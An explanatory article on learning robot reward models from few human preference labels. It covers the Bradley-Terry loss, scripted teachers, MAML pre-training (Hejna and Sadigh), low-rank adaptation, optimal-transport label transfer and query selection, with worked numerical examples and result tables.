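# Learning robot reward models from a small number of human preference labels

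## What a preference label is and how a reward model is fitted to it

Preference learning is a way to teach a robot a task. People choose which of two short behaviours they like better, a program works out a reward from their answers, and the robot is then trained on that reward.

A robot arm learning to slide a window shut moves according to a policy, a rule (usually a neural network) that takes in the current state, such as the positions of the gripper and the window handle, and outputs the next movement. Reinforcement learning improves the policy by trial and error, but it needs a reward for every step, a number that is higher the more the step helps with the task. In preference learning, this number comes from human judgments instead of a hand-written formula. A program takes two segments, each about a second long, from the arm's recorded movements and asks a person which looks better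 on video. If the gripper drifts off to the side in one clip and bumps against the handle in the other, the person picks the second. The pair with its question is a query, and the recorded answer is a preference label. Once the program has some labels, it fits a second neural network to them, the reward model, which gives each state and action a score. The policy then trains using these scores as its rewards.

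Hejna and Sadigh (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, had people teach a simulated arm to close a window, using a reward model already trained on other tasks. PEBBLE (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021), the usual baseline in this field, starts without data from other tasks and never learned to close the window from human answers. Learning from people is difficult because a person will answer only tens or perhaps hundreds of queries, while standard deep-learning methods have needed thousands.

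### Why people compare instead of writing a reward or showing the task

The alternative is to write the reward by hand. Hejna and Sadigh point out that the simplest reward for opening a door is given only when the door is open, so an arm that has not yet found the handle learns almost nothing. A denser reward combines the door's angle, the gripper's distance from the handle and anything else that matters into one number, and practitioners often get the combination wrong. On a real robot, someone also has to measure these quantities. Lee and colleagues list earlier projects that used accelerometers to detect a door opening and thermal cameras to detect pouring.

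A reward that looks right can still produce the wrong behavior. Lee and colleagues trained a simulated two-legged walker on its benchmark's reward, and it reached the maximum score while walking on one leg. After 200 preference labels from a person, the same walker used both legs.

Demonstrations avoid the formula but need somebody who can perform the task with the robot's body. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, give two examples of things people find hard to demonstrate: the motion of an arm with many joints and an aggressive driving manoeuvre. Good demonstrations can also leave out important situations. In an example from Bıyık (2021), an autonomous car that has learned to match its owner's driving causes an accident by doing so when it meets an aggressive driver unlike anything in the demonstrations.

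A person could also watch one clip and score it out of ten. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, found that people give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. Comparisons still worked much better on simulated robots when a program replaced the person, which removed human inconsistency. They attribute this to the size of rewards varying a great deal in these tasks, which makes a clip's exact total hard to predict, whereas learning from comparisons only requires predicting which clip's total is higher.

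Comparisons have a weakness too, because "which is better?" has no clear answer when one clip is faster and the other safer. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) adds that two segments may come from different stages of a task. An arm reaching for the handle and an arm pushing a half-closed window may both be doing fine. In either case, the person must still choose one or call it a tie.

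### From answers to a reward

To fit a reward model to choices, one needs an assumption about how rewards produce choices. Nearly everyone in this field takes it from Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, two statisticians who published a model of paired comparisons in 1952. Write r(s, a) for the reward model's score for action a in state s, and R(σ) for the total over all the steps of a segment σ. The Bradley-Terry model then gives the probability that a person prefers segment 1 to segment 0:

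$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^0) = \frac{e^{R(\sigma^1)}}{e^{R(\sigma^1)} + e^{R(\sigma^0)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(\sigma^1) - R(\sigma^0))}}$$

The right-hand form is the logistic function of the gap between the two totals. When the gap is zero, the probability is one half, and it rises towards 1 as the gap widens. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

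Fitting means adjusting the network's weights until its probabilities agree with the labels. Let y be 1 if the person preferred segment 1, 0 if they preferred segment 0, and 0.5 for a tie. The cross-entropy loss for one query is

$$L = -\,y \log P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^0) - (1-y)\log P(\sigma^0 \succ \sigma^1)$$

with natural logarithms, and training lowers the average of L over all the labels.

Suppose the reward model gives the clip where the gripper bumps the handle a total of 1.2, and the clip where it drifts away a total of 0.7. The difference is 0.5, so the predicted probability that a person prefers the first clip is 1/(1 + e^−0.5) = 0.622. If the person does prefer it, the loss is −log 0.622 = 0.474. If the person prefers the other clip, the loss is −log 0.378 = 0.974. If the person calls it a tie, the loss is the average of the two, 0.724. The lowest possible loss on a tie is 0.693,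 which the model reaches by giving both clips the same total.

The derivative of the loss with respect to the gap is P − y, so training on the agreeing label widens the gap and training on the disagreeing label narrows it. The derivative's magnitude is 0.378 for the agreeing label and 0.622 for the disagreeing one, and it grows the more a label contradicts the model. Because a segment's total is a plain sum over its steps, the loss has the same derivative with respect to every step's score in that segment, including the instant when the gripper touched the handle and the aimless second before it.

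The formula also assumes that the chance of a mistake approaches zero as the gap grows. In practice, people sometimes choose a much worse clip, if only through inattention. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the labeller answers at random, which lowers the probability in the example from 0.622 to 0.610. They also let labellers say that they could not compare two clips, and left those queries out of the data.

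### Why a few labels settle so little

An answer to a two-way question carries at most one bit of information, or about 1.6 bits if ties are allowed, and less if the reward model could have predicted it. Ten two-way answers have 1,024 possible combinations, so they can separate at most 1,024 groups of candidate rewards. The reward model in PEBBLE is a fairly small network with layers of 256 units, yet it has 65,536 weights to fit between a single pair of adjacent layers. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019) attributes the inefficiency of preference learning to this mismatch between binary answers and the continuous function of many variables they are used to recover.

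A preference label doesn't identify which step in a segment earned the preference. In Lee and colleagues' experiments on robot arms, a segment lasts 10 timesteps. The total of 1.2 in the example could be 0.12 at each step, or 1.2 at the moment of contact and zero at every other step. The label fits both, and only further queries in which the contact appears alongside different steps can distinguish them.

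Shortening the segments, even to a single frame, might avoid this, but Christiano and colleagues found on simulated robots that they would have needed many more comparisons for the same result. Longer segments gave more information per segment but less per frame. With very short segments, the labellers spent most of their time working out what they were looking at, and the time per answer grew in line with segment length only beyond a certain point. Christiano and colleagues chose roughly the shortest length at which that happened, one to two seconds. Lee and colleagues also got better results from segments than from single steps on a four-legged walking task, and think this is because longer segments provide context.

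The labels cannot fix the zero point of the reward. Adding the same constant to every step's reward changes both totals by the same amount if the segments are equally long, so every probability stays the same. This is harmless if every attempt at the task also lasts equally long, because the policy then does not need the zero point. The scale is not fixed either. If a handful of labels all agree with the reward model, multiplying every score by ten lowers the loss without changing the ranking of the clips. The gap of 0.5 becomes 5, and the loss falls from 0.474 to 0.007. Christiano and colleagues dealt with both issues by shifting and rescaling the learned reward to a fixed mean and spread before they trained the policy on it.

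Ambiguity is harmful when the labels don't determine what the reward should measure. Suppose the better clip in every labelled pair shows both the gripper nearer the handle and the window further shut. A reward for closing the window and a reward for being near the handle both fit these labels perfectly, so more fitting to the same labels won't help. A policy trained on the second reward will move the gripper beside the handle and leave it there. A new label on a clip of this behaviour does help, and one reason to keep asking for labels while the robot learns is to obtain such clips.

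### The loop, online and offline

The basic online method repeats five steps.

1. The arm acts. It tries to close the window under its current policy, and the program stores the states and actions.
2. The program picks queries. It cuts segments out of the store and pairs them, at random or by a rule for finding pairs worth asking about.
3. A person labels the pairs.
4. The program refits the reward model to all the labels so far, old and new.
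5. The policy trains on the refitted reward, and the arm goes back to acting.

Christiano and colleagues ran these processes in parallel. On their simulated robots, they collected a quarter of the labels on clips from an untrained policy and the rest at a rate that fell to half its initial value after two million frames. Lee and colleagues collected labels in sessions, with 64 queries every 2,400 timesteps on the easier arm tasks.

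Collecting labels throughout training is inconvenient because someone has to be available to provide them. Christiano and colleagues tested whether this was necessary by collecting all the labels at the start, and the results were poor. As the policy improves, it reaches situations that none of the early clips showed. The reward model's predictions are unreliable there, but the policy is still trained to maximize them. In the video game Pong, this sometimes produced a player that had learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so the same volley repeated endlessly.

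Offline preference learning uses a fixed dataset of robot behaviour instead of collecting new behaviour during training. A person labels some pairs of segments from the dataset, the program fits the reward model to those labels and uses it to score every step in the dataset, and the policy trains on the scored data. In *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Luu, Kim and colleagues, 2026), labelling stops at ten pairs, and a program infers the labels for many thousands more. The labelling fits into one sitting, and the robot can't damage anything during training because it doesn't move.

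Queries drawn from a fixed dataset cannot cover behaviour the dataset lacks. If it has no clip of an arm idling beside the handle, no query can show that idling is worthless. How much this matters depends on how well the data cover the task. Offline training methods commonly keep the policy close to the behaviour in the data, whereas the policy in the Pong experiment was free to move into new situations, so the Pong result does not imply that offline learning must fail. The two arrangements can also be combined. Torne and colleagues describe their method for real robot arms as one that runs either once on a fixed dataset or in rounds of new behaviour, new labels and a new policy.

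### The scripted teacher

In most published experiments, a program called the scripted teacher answers the queries instead of a person. The simulated tasks come with a hand-written reward, called the ground-truth reward, which the experimenters hide from the learner. The scripted teacher adds up this reward over each of the two segments and picks the segment with the larger total. Luu and colleagues call this common practice for evaluation in the field.

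Lee and colleagues give two reasons for using a scripted teacher instead of a person. The labels come immediately, so experiments run faster, and because the ground-truth reward defines the task, they can measure the finished policy by that same reward. Human labeling is slower: the contractors who worked for Christiano and colleagues took three to five seconds on an average query. At that pace, a person would need 21 to 35 hours to give 25,000 labels, one of the budgets in PEBBLE's experiments, and Lee and colleagues ran every experiment ten times to average out luck.

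Many of these tests use Meta-World, a simulated benchmark in which one robot arm does jobs such as opening a drawer, closing a window, pressing a button or pushing a block. Researchers usually report the success rate, the share of attempts in which the arm completes the job. Lee and colleagues varied the starting and goal positions between attempts so that a policy could not just memorise one motion. Hejna and Sadigh note that some of the jobs are especially hard to teach by preference because they have several stages. People can't judge where the arm places a block until it has learned to grasp one, so the arm learns only the first half of the job from early labels.

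Unlike a person, a scripted teacher in its basic form makes no mistakes and can rank two clips that differ only slightly. Hejna and Sadigh found that real users could not tell apart the clips in many of the queries their program chose, so they had to add a skip button. The ground-truth reward can also depend on things a viewer cannot see. The standard simulated robots lose reward for using large torques at their joints, and Christiano and colleagues removed that penalty because the torques are not visible on video.

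The best early evidence on how far scripted teachers understate the number of human labels needed comes from "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences", which tested both kinds of teacher on the same tasks. On simulated robots, a human label was generally worth between half a scripted label and a whole one, depending on the task. The exception was Ant, a four-legged robot, where people did clearly better than the script, apparently because the helpful instructions they were given told them to prefer clips in which it stood upright. On most of the Atari games, human labels did about as well as the same number of scripted ones or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer scripted ones. The human results come from single runs and the scripted results are averages of three or five runs, so these ratios are rough. They do suggest that a label count from a scripted teacher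 more often underestimates than overestimates how many labels a person would have to give.

### How the label counts grew

Learning from comparisons is older than deep learning, and the early versions used simple rewards. Sadigh and colleagues, working on simulated driving, used a program that constructed each query so that the answer would rule out as large a volume of the remaining candidate rewards as possible. They then tested the method with real people. It needed few labels because the reward was a weighted sum of features chosen in advance, so the labels had to determine only a few weights. Hejna and Sadigh later judged such rewards too inexpressive for complex robot tasks.

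In the same year, Christiano and colleagues replaced the weighted sum with a neural network, which needed more labels. They used 700 human labels for each simulated robot task, and the results nearly matched training on the true reward. For each Atari game they used 5,500. A one-legged robot learned to do backflips, for which no reward existed, from 900 labels that a member of their team gave in under an hour. They estimated that 5,000 labels cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for computing in the same run, and concluded that using fewer labels would bring little further benefit.

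In 2021 Lee and colleagues reduced the number of scripted labels needed for simulated walking and running to between 400 and 1,400, chiefly by letting the robot explore before the first query and by reusing old experience. The same method had larger budgets for the robot-arm tasks in Meta-World, with 2,500 to 10,000 labels for the easier tasks and 25,000 or 50,000 for opening a drawer and for sweeping a block into a hole. When the researchers gave the labels themselves, they needed far fewer, with 50 for a backflip and 200 to make a four-legged robot wave a leg. But those behaviours have no ground-truth reward, so the evidence that the robots learned them is video, and neither involves handling an object.

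In 2026, Luu and colleagues still put the usual requirement at hundreds to thousands of labels. Hejna and Sadigh consider thousands too many to reasonably ask of a person, but describe about a hundred as "not too daunting".

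## Pre-training the reward model on earlier tasks

A reward model that starts from random weights has to learn everything from the new labels, even things that hold for almost any robot arm task, such as that the gripper should reach the object. Hejna and Sadigh do most of this learning before the first query. They pre-train the reward model on comparisons from ten earlier tasks, so a person's labels for closing a window only have to adjust it. They expect this to work because most tasks have rewards made up of parts of other tasks' rewards, so data on opening windows and drawers should help with a door.

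### How MAML finds a starting point

Hejna and Sadigh pre-train the reward model with Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning (MAML), an algorithm that Chelsea Finn, Pieter Abbeel and Sergey Levine published in 2017. MAML looks for weights that may not suit any one task but become good for a task after a few small steps on its labels. Fitting one reward model to the pooled labels from all earlier tasks would be simpler, but the tasks can contradict each other, since the better clip for opening a drawer is the worse one for closing it.

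Write ψ for the reward model's weights, D_i for the labels of earlier task i, and L for the cross-entropy loss averaged over a set of labels. The inner step adapts the weights to one task:

$$\psi_i' = \psi - \alpha \nabla_\psi L(\psi, D_i)$$

The outer step then changes the starting weights so that the loss after adaptation, summed over the earlier tasks, goes down:

$$\psi \leftarrow \psi - \beta \nabla_\psi \sum_i L(\psi_i', D_i)$$

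Here α and β are step sizes. The outer step computes the loss at the adapted weights ψ′ but takes the gradient with respect to the starting weights ψ, which requires differentiating through the inner step. Hejna and Sadigh use four tasks per outer step in their experiments, with 32 comparisons per task for adapting the weights and 32 for computing the loss afterward.

Here is one inner step with a linear reward. Suppose each segment has two features, how far the gripper approached the handle and how far the window closed. The starting weights are (1, 0), so the reward depends only on the approach. A person prefers segment 1, whose features exceed those of segment 0 by (0.2, 1.0). The gap in reward is 1 × 0.2 + 0 × 1.0 = 0.2, and the predicted probability of this preference is 0.55. The derivative of the loss with respect to the gap is 0.55 − 1 = −0.45, and multiplying it by the feature difference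 gives a gradient of (−0.09, −0.45). With a step size of 1, the weights become about (1.09, 0.45), which raises the gap to 0.67 and the predicted probability to 0.66. The window weight changes five times as much as the approach weight because the segments differ five times as much in that feature.

Suppose there are two earlier tasks, closing the window and opening it, with one label each. In both, the better clip has the gripper 0.2 nearer the handle. The window moves 1.0 towards closed in the first task and 1.0 towards open in the second. The inner step moves the weights from (1, 0) to (1.09, 0.45) for closing and (1.09, −0.45) for opening. When the outer step adds the two tasks' gradients, the window components cancel and the approach components add up. With β = 1, the starting weights move from (1, 0) to about (1.10, 0). The starting weights therefore reflect the approach to the handle,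 which both tasks share, but the direction the window should move has to be learned from the new labels.

Pooling the labels would also have left the second weight at zero here. The two methods differ when the reward model is a neural network, which learns its features as well as the weights on them. A feature whose weight stays at zero cannot lower the pooled training loss, but it can lower the MAML loss because the inner step can change that weight. If the network doubled the scale of the window feature, so that the clips differed by 2.0 instead of 1.0, the same inner step would raise the predicted probability from 0.55 to 0.88. MAML therefore favours features whose weights a handful of labels can make either positive or negative.

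### Where the earlier comparisons come from

The earlier tasks don't need human labels. If stored robot data includes recorded rewards, a scripted teacher can use them to label it. If only the policies for the earlier tasks are available, Hejna and Sadigh suggest labelling behaviour from a task's own policy as preferred to behaviour from other tasks' policies. Their experiments, however, use ground-truth rewards throughout.

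They took ten Meta-World tasks and made 25 variations of each by moving the objects and goals. For each variation they ran 52 episodes: 15 with the benchmark's expert policy for that variation, 25 with policies for other variations of the same task, ten with an expert policy for a different task, and two with random actions. They also added noise to the actions. Expert episodes alone would show few failures, and a reward model has to score those too. From each variation's data they drew 6,000 pairs at random and labelled them with a program. This gave them 1.5 million preference labels (10 × 25 × 6,000) before the first query on a new task.

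Liu, Du and colleagues (2023), in *PEARL*, object that needing millions of earlier labels makes the approach impractical in many situations. How serious this problem is depends on whether people or a program gives the labels. At three to five seconds per label, people would need about 1,250 to 2,100 hours to give 1.5 million. A program needs no human time to label, but it does need a reward function for each earlier task, which somebody must have written. A laboratory that already has these functions for ten tasks can save a lot of human labour on the eleventh. A laboratory that turned to preferences because it couldn't write reward functions can't generate labels this way, though it could label by policy if that works as well.

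### Going back to the start after each batch of labels

In the main experiments, labels for the new task arrive in sessions of 8 to 20. After each session, the program discards the adapted weights and adapts the pre-trained ones again, using all the labels so far.

Adaptation starts over from the pre-trained weights because MAML has prepared only those weights to be a good starting point. Weights already adapted to the first eight labels lack this preparation and reflect what the arm was doing early on. As the arm's behaviour changes, new labels change which reward fits best, and starting over lets the adaptation take all the labels into account together.

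To test this, Hejna and Sadigh ran a version called "Init", which starts from the same pre-trained weights but updates them in the ordinary way, without returning to them. Init generally did better than PEBBLE and worse than the full method, so the pre-trained weights help by themselves, and the full method's way of adapting them helps further. It is harder to say how much of that further improvement comes from returning to the pre-trained weights, because Init also uses a different optimizer, standard Adam.

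In practice the adaptation takes more than a few steps. The program runs up to 40 and stops early if the reward model agrees with 95% of the labels. If agreement is still below 95% after 40 steps, the program trains the reward model further with Adam. Only the reward model is pre-trained, and the policy learns the new task from scratch.

### Six new tasks with scripted labels

Hejna and Sadigh tested the method on six Meta-World tasks that were not among the ten. They used up to 200 scripted labels each for closing a window and closing a door, 500 each for unlocking a door and pressing a button, 1,000 for opening a drawer, and 2,500 for sweeping a block into a hole. They set these limits at about a twentieth of the largest number of labels used with PEBBLE, which was 50,000 for the sweeping task.

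The policies reached success rates near 100% on almost all the tasks. On every task except pressing the button, they did as well as policies trained on the ground-truth reward. PEBBLE learned nothing useful from the reduced label budgets, and with 20 times as many labels it did about as well as the pre-trained method. Hejna and Sadigh then halved their own budgets, and performance hardly changed on closing the window (100 labels), unlocking the door (250) and sweeping (1,250).

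They ran PEBBLE without its initial free-exploration phase, which could have put it at a disadvantage. They report that the phase made little difference on these arm tasks, and that their other settings changes, such as using 25-step segments, improved PEBBLE as well.

A factor of 20 is a large saving, but the old and new tasks were very similar. All 16 came from one benchmark and used the same simulated arm, with the same kinds of state and action. The result gives little evidence of how much pre-training would help a robot whose earlier tasks were of a different kind from the new one.

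### Labels from people

One expert, who knew preference learning and both benchmarks, gave all the labels in the main human test. The four tasks were moving a point to a hidden goal (36 labels per policy), moving the tip of a simple arm to a hidden goal in Reacher (48), Window Close (64) and Door Close (100). Skipped queries counted towards these budgets. For each task, the expert trained four policies at the same time, two with Hejna and Sadigh's method and two with PEBBLE. Going through the queries for all four policies took about 45 minutes for Window Close and an hour for Door Close, including waits while the policies trained.

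These label counts are well below the scripted ones. The window task used 200 scripted labels, or 100 in the halved version, while 64 labels from the expert were enough for the arm to make progress.

Pre-training also made the labelling easier. On the two Meta-World tasks, the expert skipped fewer queries with the pre-trained method and agreed with the ground-truth reward more often. Near the end of the window runs, a query from the pre-trained method compared a closed window with an open one, while PEBBLE's query at the same point showed two arm positions that were hard to tell apart. Hejna and Sadigh think the pre-trained reward sends the arm towards the objects early, and that clips in which something happens to an object are easier to judge. On the simpler Reacher task, they found no clear difference in difficulty.

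For Reacher, three more people took part, all familiar with robot learning, making four users. Each gave 48 labels to train a policy with the pre-trained method and another 48 to train one with PEBBLE. The pre-trained method performed better for every user, though its performance declined when a user's label accuracy fell below about 75%. That threshold is a rough indication at best, because there was only one policy per user and method. None of the four was a novice, so the study doesn't show how well the method would work for an ordinary household user.

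### The Franka arm

Hejna and Sadigh also tried the method on a real robot, a Franka Panda arm, which had to move its gripper or push a 5 cm wide block to a hidden point. They did all the pre-training and policy training in simulation. Pre-training used 6,000 scripted queries for each of 75 reaching goals and 20,000 for each of 16 pushing goals. For each new goal, they allowed 200 more labels for reaching and 2,000 for pushing, then ran the policies on the real arm.

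The table gives the average final distance from the goal, beside the distance that they themselves defined as success.

| Task | Pre-trained method | PEBBLE | Success threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach, first goal | 6.1 ± 4.1 cm | 10.5 ± 5.6 cm | 2.5 cm |
| Reach, second goal | 5.6 ± 0.9 cm | 12.9 ± 6.7 cm | 2.5 cm |
| Push, first goal | 18.8 ± 17.5 cm | 28.0 ± 6.5 cm | 5 cm |
| Push, second goal | 5.6 ± 3.5 cm | 17.3 ± 9.7 cm | 5 cm |

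The pre-trained method came closer in every row, but its average never met the 5 cm threshold. Some individual pushes may have met it, since one average was 5.6 cm with a spread of 3.5 cm. Both methods did better on the second pushing goal, probably because the cameras tracked the block better on that side of the table.

These runs on the real Franka arm seem to have used only labels generated by a program. Hejna and Sadigh list the Franka settings only under artificial feedback, and the human sessions they describe cover just the four simulated tasks.

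### Changing only a small part of the reward model

Adapting a pre-trained reward model normally changes all of its weights, so a few hundred labels can damage what it has already learned. *FLoRA* (Marta, Holk and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem when a robot can already do a task but somebody wants it done in another style. In one simulation, an arm could already close a drawer, and 200 scripted labels favoured closing it from the right. After ordinary fine-tuning, the reward model gave high scores only in a narrow region of the possible states. A policy trained on it avoided the left side, but it might push against the table from the right instead of closing the drawer. The paper calls this catastrophic reward forgetting.

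Their remedy is low-rank adaptation, a technique first developed for language models. It freezes each layer's weight matrix W₀ and adds the product of two thin matrices, A and B, to it. For an input x the layer computes

$$h = W_0 x + \frac{\alpha}{r} B A x$$

where r is the number of rows in A and of columns in B, and α here is a constant that sets how strongly the added part counts. The new labels train only A and B. In a layer that connects 256 units to 256 others, W₀ has 65,536 weights. With r = 16, A and B together have 8,192, an eighth as many. B starts at zero, so the adapted model begins as an exact copy of the old one, and the labels can move it away only through this narrow addition.

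Marta and colleagues compared this with fine-tuning the whole reward model on six simulated tasks, with 20 to 400 new labels. They measured each policy by its total reward on the original task and by a separate reward for the style. Higher is better for both, even when the values are negative.

| Task and new labels | Original task: FLoRA | Original task: fine-tuning | Style: FLoRA | Style: fine-tuning |
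|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press button, 200 | 1,044 | 210 | −13 | −22 |
| Close drawer, 200 | 3,576 | 2,971 | −94 | −18 |
| Close drawer, 400 | 4,622 | 3,412 | −3.9 | −10.7 |
| Two-legged walker, 100 | 686 | 333 | 917 | 864 |
| Cheetah, 20 | 429 | 210 | −92 | −56 |

FLoRA kept more of the original task in all 12 tested combinations of task and label count, and did better on the new style in eight. The differences vary a lot between runs. For the drawer task with 200 labels, the spread over five runs is about 900 on either side of both averages. Giving the added matrices more weight favours the new style over the original task.

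They liken the fine-tuning baseline to Hejna and Sadigh's method, but the baseline doesn't test that method because its reward model was trained on 500 to 20,000 scripted labels from a single task, with no MAML stage to prepare it for adaptation. The experiments show that naive fine-tuning causes forgetting, but not whether a MAML-trained reward model would forget as badly.

Marta and colleagues also tested the methods on two real robots, again with policies trained in simulation. Spot, a four-legged robot, had learned to follow a person and now had to keep to one particular side. After 100 labels, it succeeded in 65% of 20 attempts with FLoRA, against 10% with fine-tuning. SURF, a method that adds labels inferred by a program, reached 75%, but Spot's built-in collision avoidance activated in 40% of attempts with SURF, compared with 10% with FLoRA. A Franka arm had to close a drawer slowly.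 After 200 labels, it pushed the drawer in by an average of 2.6 cm with FLoRA, 1.4 cm with SURF and almost nothing with fine-tuning. It also moved most slowly with FLoRA. No method closed the drawer completely, because the real drawer's spring behaved differently from the simulated one. A program gave the labels for both robots. Marta and colleagues say they saw no difference when they answered the queries themselves, but they give no figures.

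### Transferring labels instead of weights

Liu and colleagues transfer the preference labels from an earlier task, but not its reward model. They take four clips from the earlier task, two from a good policy and two from a random one, with a label for every pair. They also take four unlabelled clips from the new task, and look for the matching between the two sets that best preserves the distances between clips.

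Let d_s(x_i, x_i′) be the distance between two clips of the earlier task and d_t(y_j, y_j′) the distance between two clips of the new one. A table T records how strongly each old clip i corresponds to each new clip j. The program chooses T to minimise

$$\sum_{i,i',j,j'} \left| d_s(x_i, x_{i'}) - d_t(y_j, y_{j'}) \right|^2 T_{ij}\, T_{i'j'}$$

This is the Gromov-Wasserstein distance from optimal transport, which studies the most efficient way to turn one distribution into another. It never compares an old clip with a new one directly, so the two tasks can describe their states with different numbers of variables, though the actions must be of the same kind. The program labels a new pair (j, j′) by summing the old labels, each weighted by T_ij T_i′j′, and rounding the result to a preference for one clip.

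Suppose the two good clips of pressing a button are 1 unit apart, the two bad clips are 4 apart, and the good clips are 10 from the bad ones. If the new task also has a close pair and a looser pair with a wide gap between them, the program matches the close pair to the good clips and the looser pair to the bad clips, and so marks the close pair as better. The matching doesn't use labels, so if the close pair in the new task were the bad clips, the program would wrongly mark them as better.

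Over ten pairs of tasks, the transferred labels agreed with the ground-truth reward 74.9% of the time on average, ranging from 63% for lifting a cube to 87% for opening a window. To handle the wrong labels, Liu and colleagues have the reward model output a mean and a variance for each step's reward, and train it on random draws from that distribution as well as on the mean. Policies trained this way succeeded in 78.1% of attempts, compared with 71.2% without the variance and 83.8% with a standard reward model trained on scripted labels for the new task. For opening a window, training on the transferred labels plus five scripted ones worked better than training on 100 scripted labels.

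Liu and colleagues call this zero-shot transfer, meaning that the new task needs no human labels. This claim needs some qualification for the Meta-World tasks, because they collected the new task's clips by running PEBBLE on it with 2,000 to 8,000 scripted labels. Those labels therefore influenced which clips the transferred labels had to compare. The tests on Robomimic don't have this problem, because its data are movements that people demonstrated by controlling a robot arm. There the transferred labels were 70% accurate for moving a can and 63% accurate for lifting a cube, where guessing would give 50%. Success rates with them were still close to those with scripted labels, at 35% against 36% for the can and 74% against 69% for the cube.

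The choice of earlier task also mattered surprisingly little. Opening a window scored 87% whether the labels came from pressing a button or closing a faucet, opening a drawer scored 77% either way, and sweeping scored 68% to 70%. Using 16 earlier clips instead of four made no difference. This suggests that the model mostly transfers a general contrast between purposeful and aimless movement, which would help early in training but not with the finer details of how to do the task.

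### Choosing among policies trained in advance

With Hejna and Sadigh's method, the arm still has to learn a new policy once the reward model has adapted. Ren, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Meta Reinforcement Learning for Preference-based Fast Adaptation*, remove that stage too. They train one policy on many tasks and give it an extra input, a list of five numbers that represents the task. Changing these numbers changes what the robot does. They also train a model that predicts, for any setting of the numbers, which of two clips the teacher would prefer. A new task then requires no further training. The program draws candidate settings and picks the one for which the model wrongly predicts the fewest of the teacher's answers.

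The maximum pool size depends on how many wrong answers the program must tolerate. If up to two of ten two-way answers may be wrong, each candidate accounts for 56 of the 1,024 possible combinations of answers: one with no errors, ten with one error and 45 with two. Dividing 1,024 by 56 gives room for 18 candidates, which matches Ren and colleagues' formula, so ten such answers are enough to choose one of 18 ready-made behaviours.

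To choose each query, the program first counts the sequences of future answers that would leave each candidate with at most two errors. The sum of these counts is Berlekamp's volume, a quantity from information theory. Before the first query it is 18 × 56 = 1,008. The two possible answers to a query divide this total between them, so the program checks 100 random pairs and picks the one that divides it most evenly. Ten exact halvings would reduce the total to about one.

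Ren and colleagues tested this method on six simulated walking and running problems, with ten queries answered by a program that was wrong 20% of the time. The method did better than random queries and better than a plain binary search, which ignores a candidate after its first error. With error-free answers, binary search did just as well. The method allows for two errors, and at a 20% error rate about a third of runs will contain more. Its performance did drop compared with error-free answers, but much less than that of binary search.

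They also had a person answer 200 queries on each of three of the problems, enough for 20 runs of ten queries. The person's error rate was 6.2%, and the results were better than with the scripted teacher. But the questions were easy, because the person saw the robot's path drawn as a line beside an arrow for the goal, and in two of the three problems the only unknown was whether the robot should go forwards or backwards.

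Hejna and Sadigh adapted the reward because they expected adapting a policy to need more queries. Ren and colleagues' ten-query result doesn't refute that, because their tasks involve no objects and differ only in a direction, speed or target location. It does show that a few queries can be enough when the possible tasks are very similar.

### When pre-training hurts

Hejna and Sadigh expect a reward model trained from scratch to do better than an adapted one on a new task far outside the earlier ones, but they don't test this. The closest evidence is from Liu and colleagues, who measured the distance between tasks in ten pairs and found that label accuracy tended to fall as the distance grew (correlation −0.67). They add that the method does worse across large gaps, such as between simulated walking robots.

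Ren and colleagues' method has a stricter limit. The program draws candidates only from around the tasks it trained on, so if none suits the new task, more labels can't produce one. They also assume that only the reward changes between tasks, so the method doesn't cover changes such as a heavier object or a more slippery floor.

Pre-training can also hinder learning when the new task resembles the earlier ones. In the human test, PEBBLE made real progress on Door Close but failed on the window task. Hejna and Sadigh attribute this to the arm being able to shut the door just by slamming into it. Their pre-trained reward model favoured moving to the handle first, an approach that suits most of the earlier tasks, and they cite Door Close as a case where pre-training constrained the reward too much. The program keeps adapting the reward model until it fits 95% of the labels, so the preference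 for the handle probably persists mainly in situations the labels don't cover. With 200 scripted labels instead of the expert's 100, the pre-trained method solved Door Close as well as training on the true reward did. More labels may therefore be enough to override such a preference, although the switch from a human to a scripted teacher could also explain the difference.

Checking whether pre-training helps requires no extra labels. One can train a second reward model from random weights on the same labels and compare how well the two models predict the next session's answers before either has trained on them. If the second model predicts better for several sessions in a row, pre-training on the earlier tasks is probably making the reward model worse.

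## Leaving the labels less to decide

Pre-training gives the reward model a better starting point, but the new labels can still change all of its weights. Another way to manage with few labels is to fix most of the reward before the first query, leaving only a few unknowns to learn from the answers. However, the fixed part may be wrong, and in most of these methods no number of labels can correct it.

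### Weighted sums of hand-chosen features

The most restrictive form is the weighted sum of features that Sadigh and colleagues used in 2017, where only the weights are unknown. With two features, how far the window closed (c) and how fast the gripper moved (s), a segment σ has the total reward

$$R(\sigma) = w_c\,\phi_c(\sigma) + w_s\,\phi_s(\sigma)$$

If the person never makes a mistake, a preference for segment 1 over segment 0 means that w_c Δ_c + w_s Δ_s > 0, where Δ_c and Δ_s are segment 1's feature values minus segment 0's. On a plot with one weight on each axis, the boundary of this inequality is a line through the origin, and the answer rules out the half-plane on one side of it. Doubling both weights leaves every ranking unchanged, so only the direction of (w_c, w_s) matters. Before the first answer, that direction could lie anywhere on a full circle.

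| The preferred clip, compared with the other | What the answer implies | Directions left |
|---|---|---|
| Closes the window 1 unit further, same speed | w_c > 0 | 180° |
| Closes it equally far, 1 unit slower | w_s < 0 | 90° |
| Closes it 1 unit further, 1 unit faster | w_c + w_s > 0 | 45° |
| Closes it 1 unit less, 2 units slower | w_c + 2w_s < 0 | 18° |

If w_c is 1, these four answers put w_s between −1 and −0.5, so the person would give up half a unit to one unit of closing to avoid one unit of speed. Ten answers that each halved the remaining range would narrow it from a full circle to about a third of a degree.

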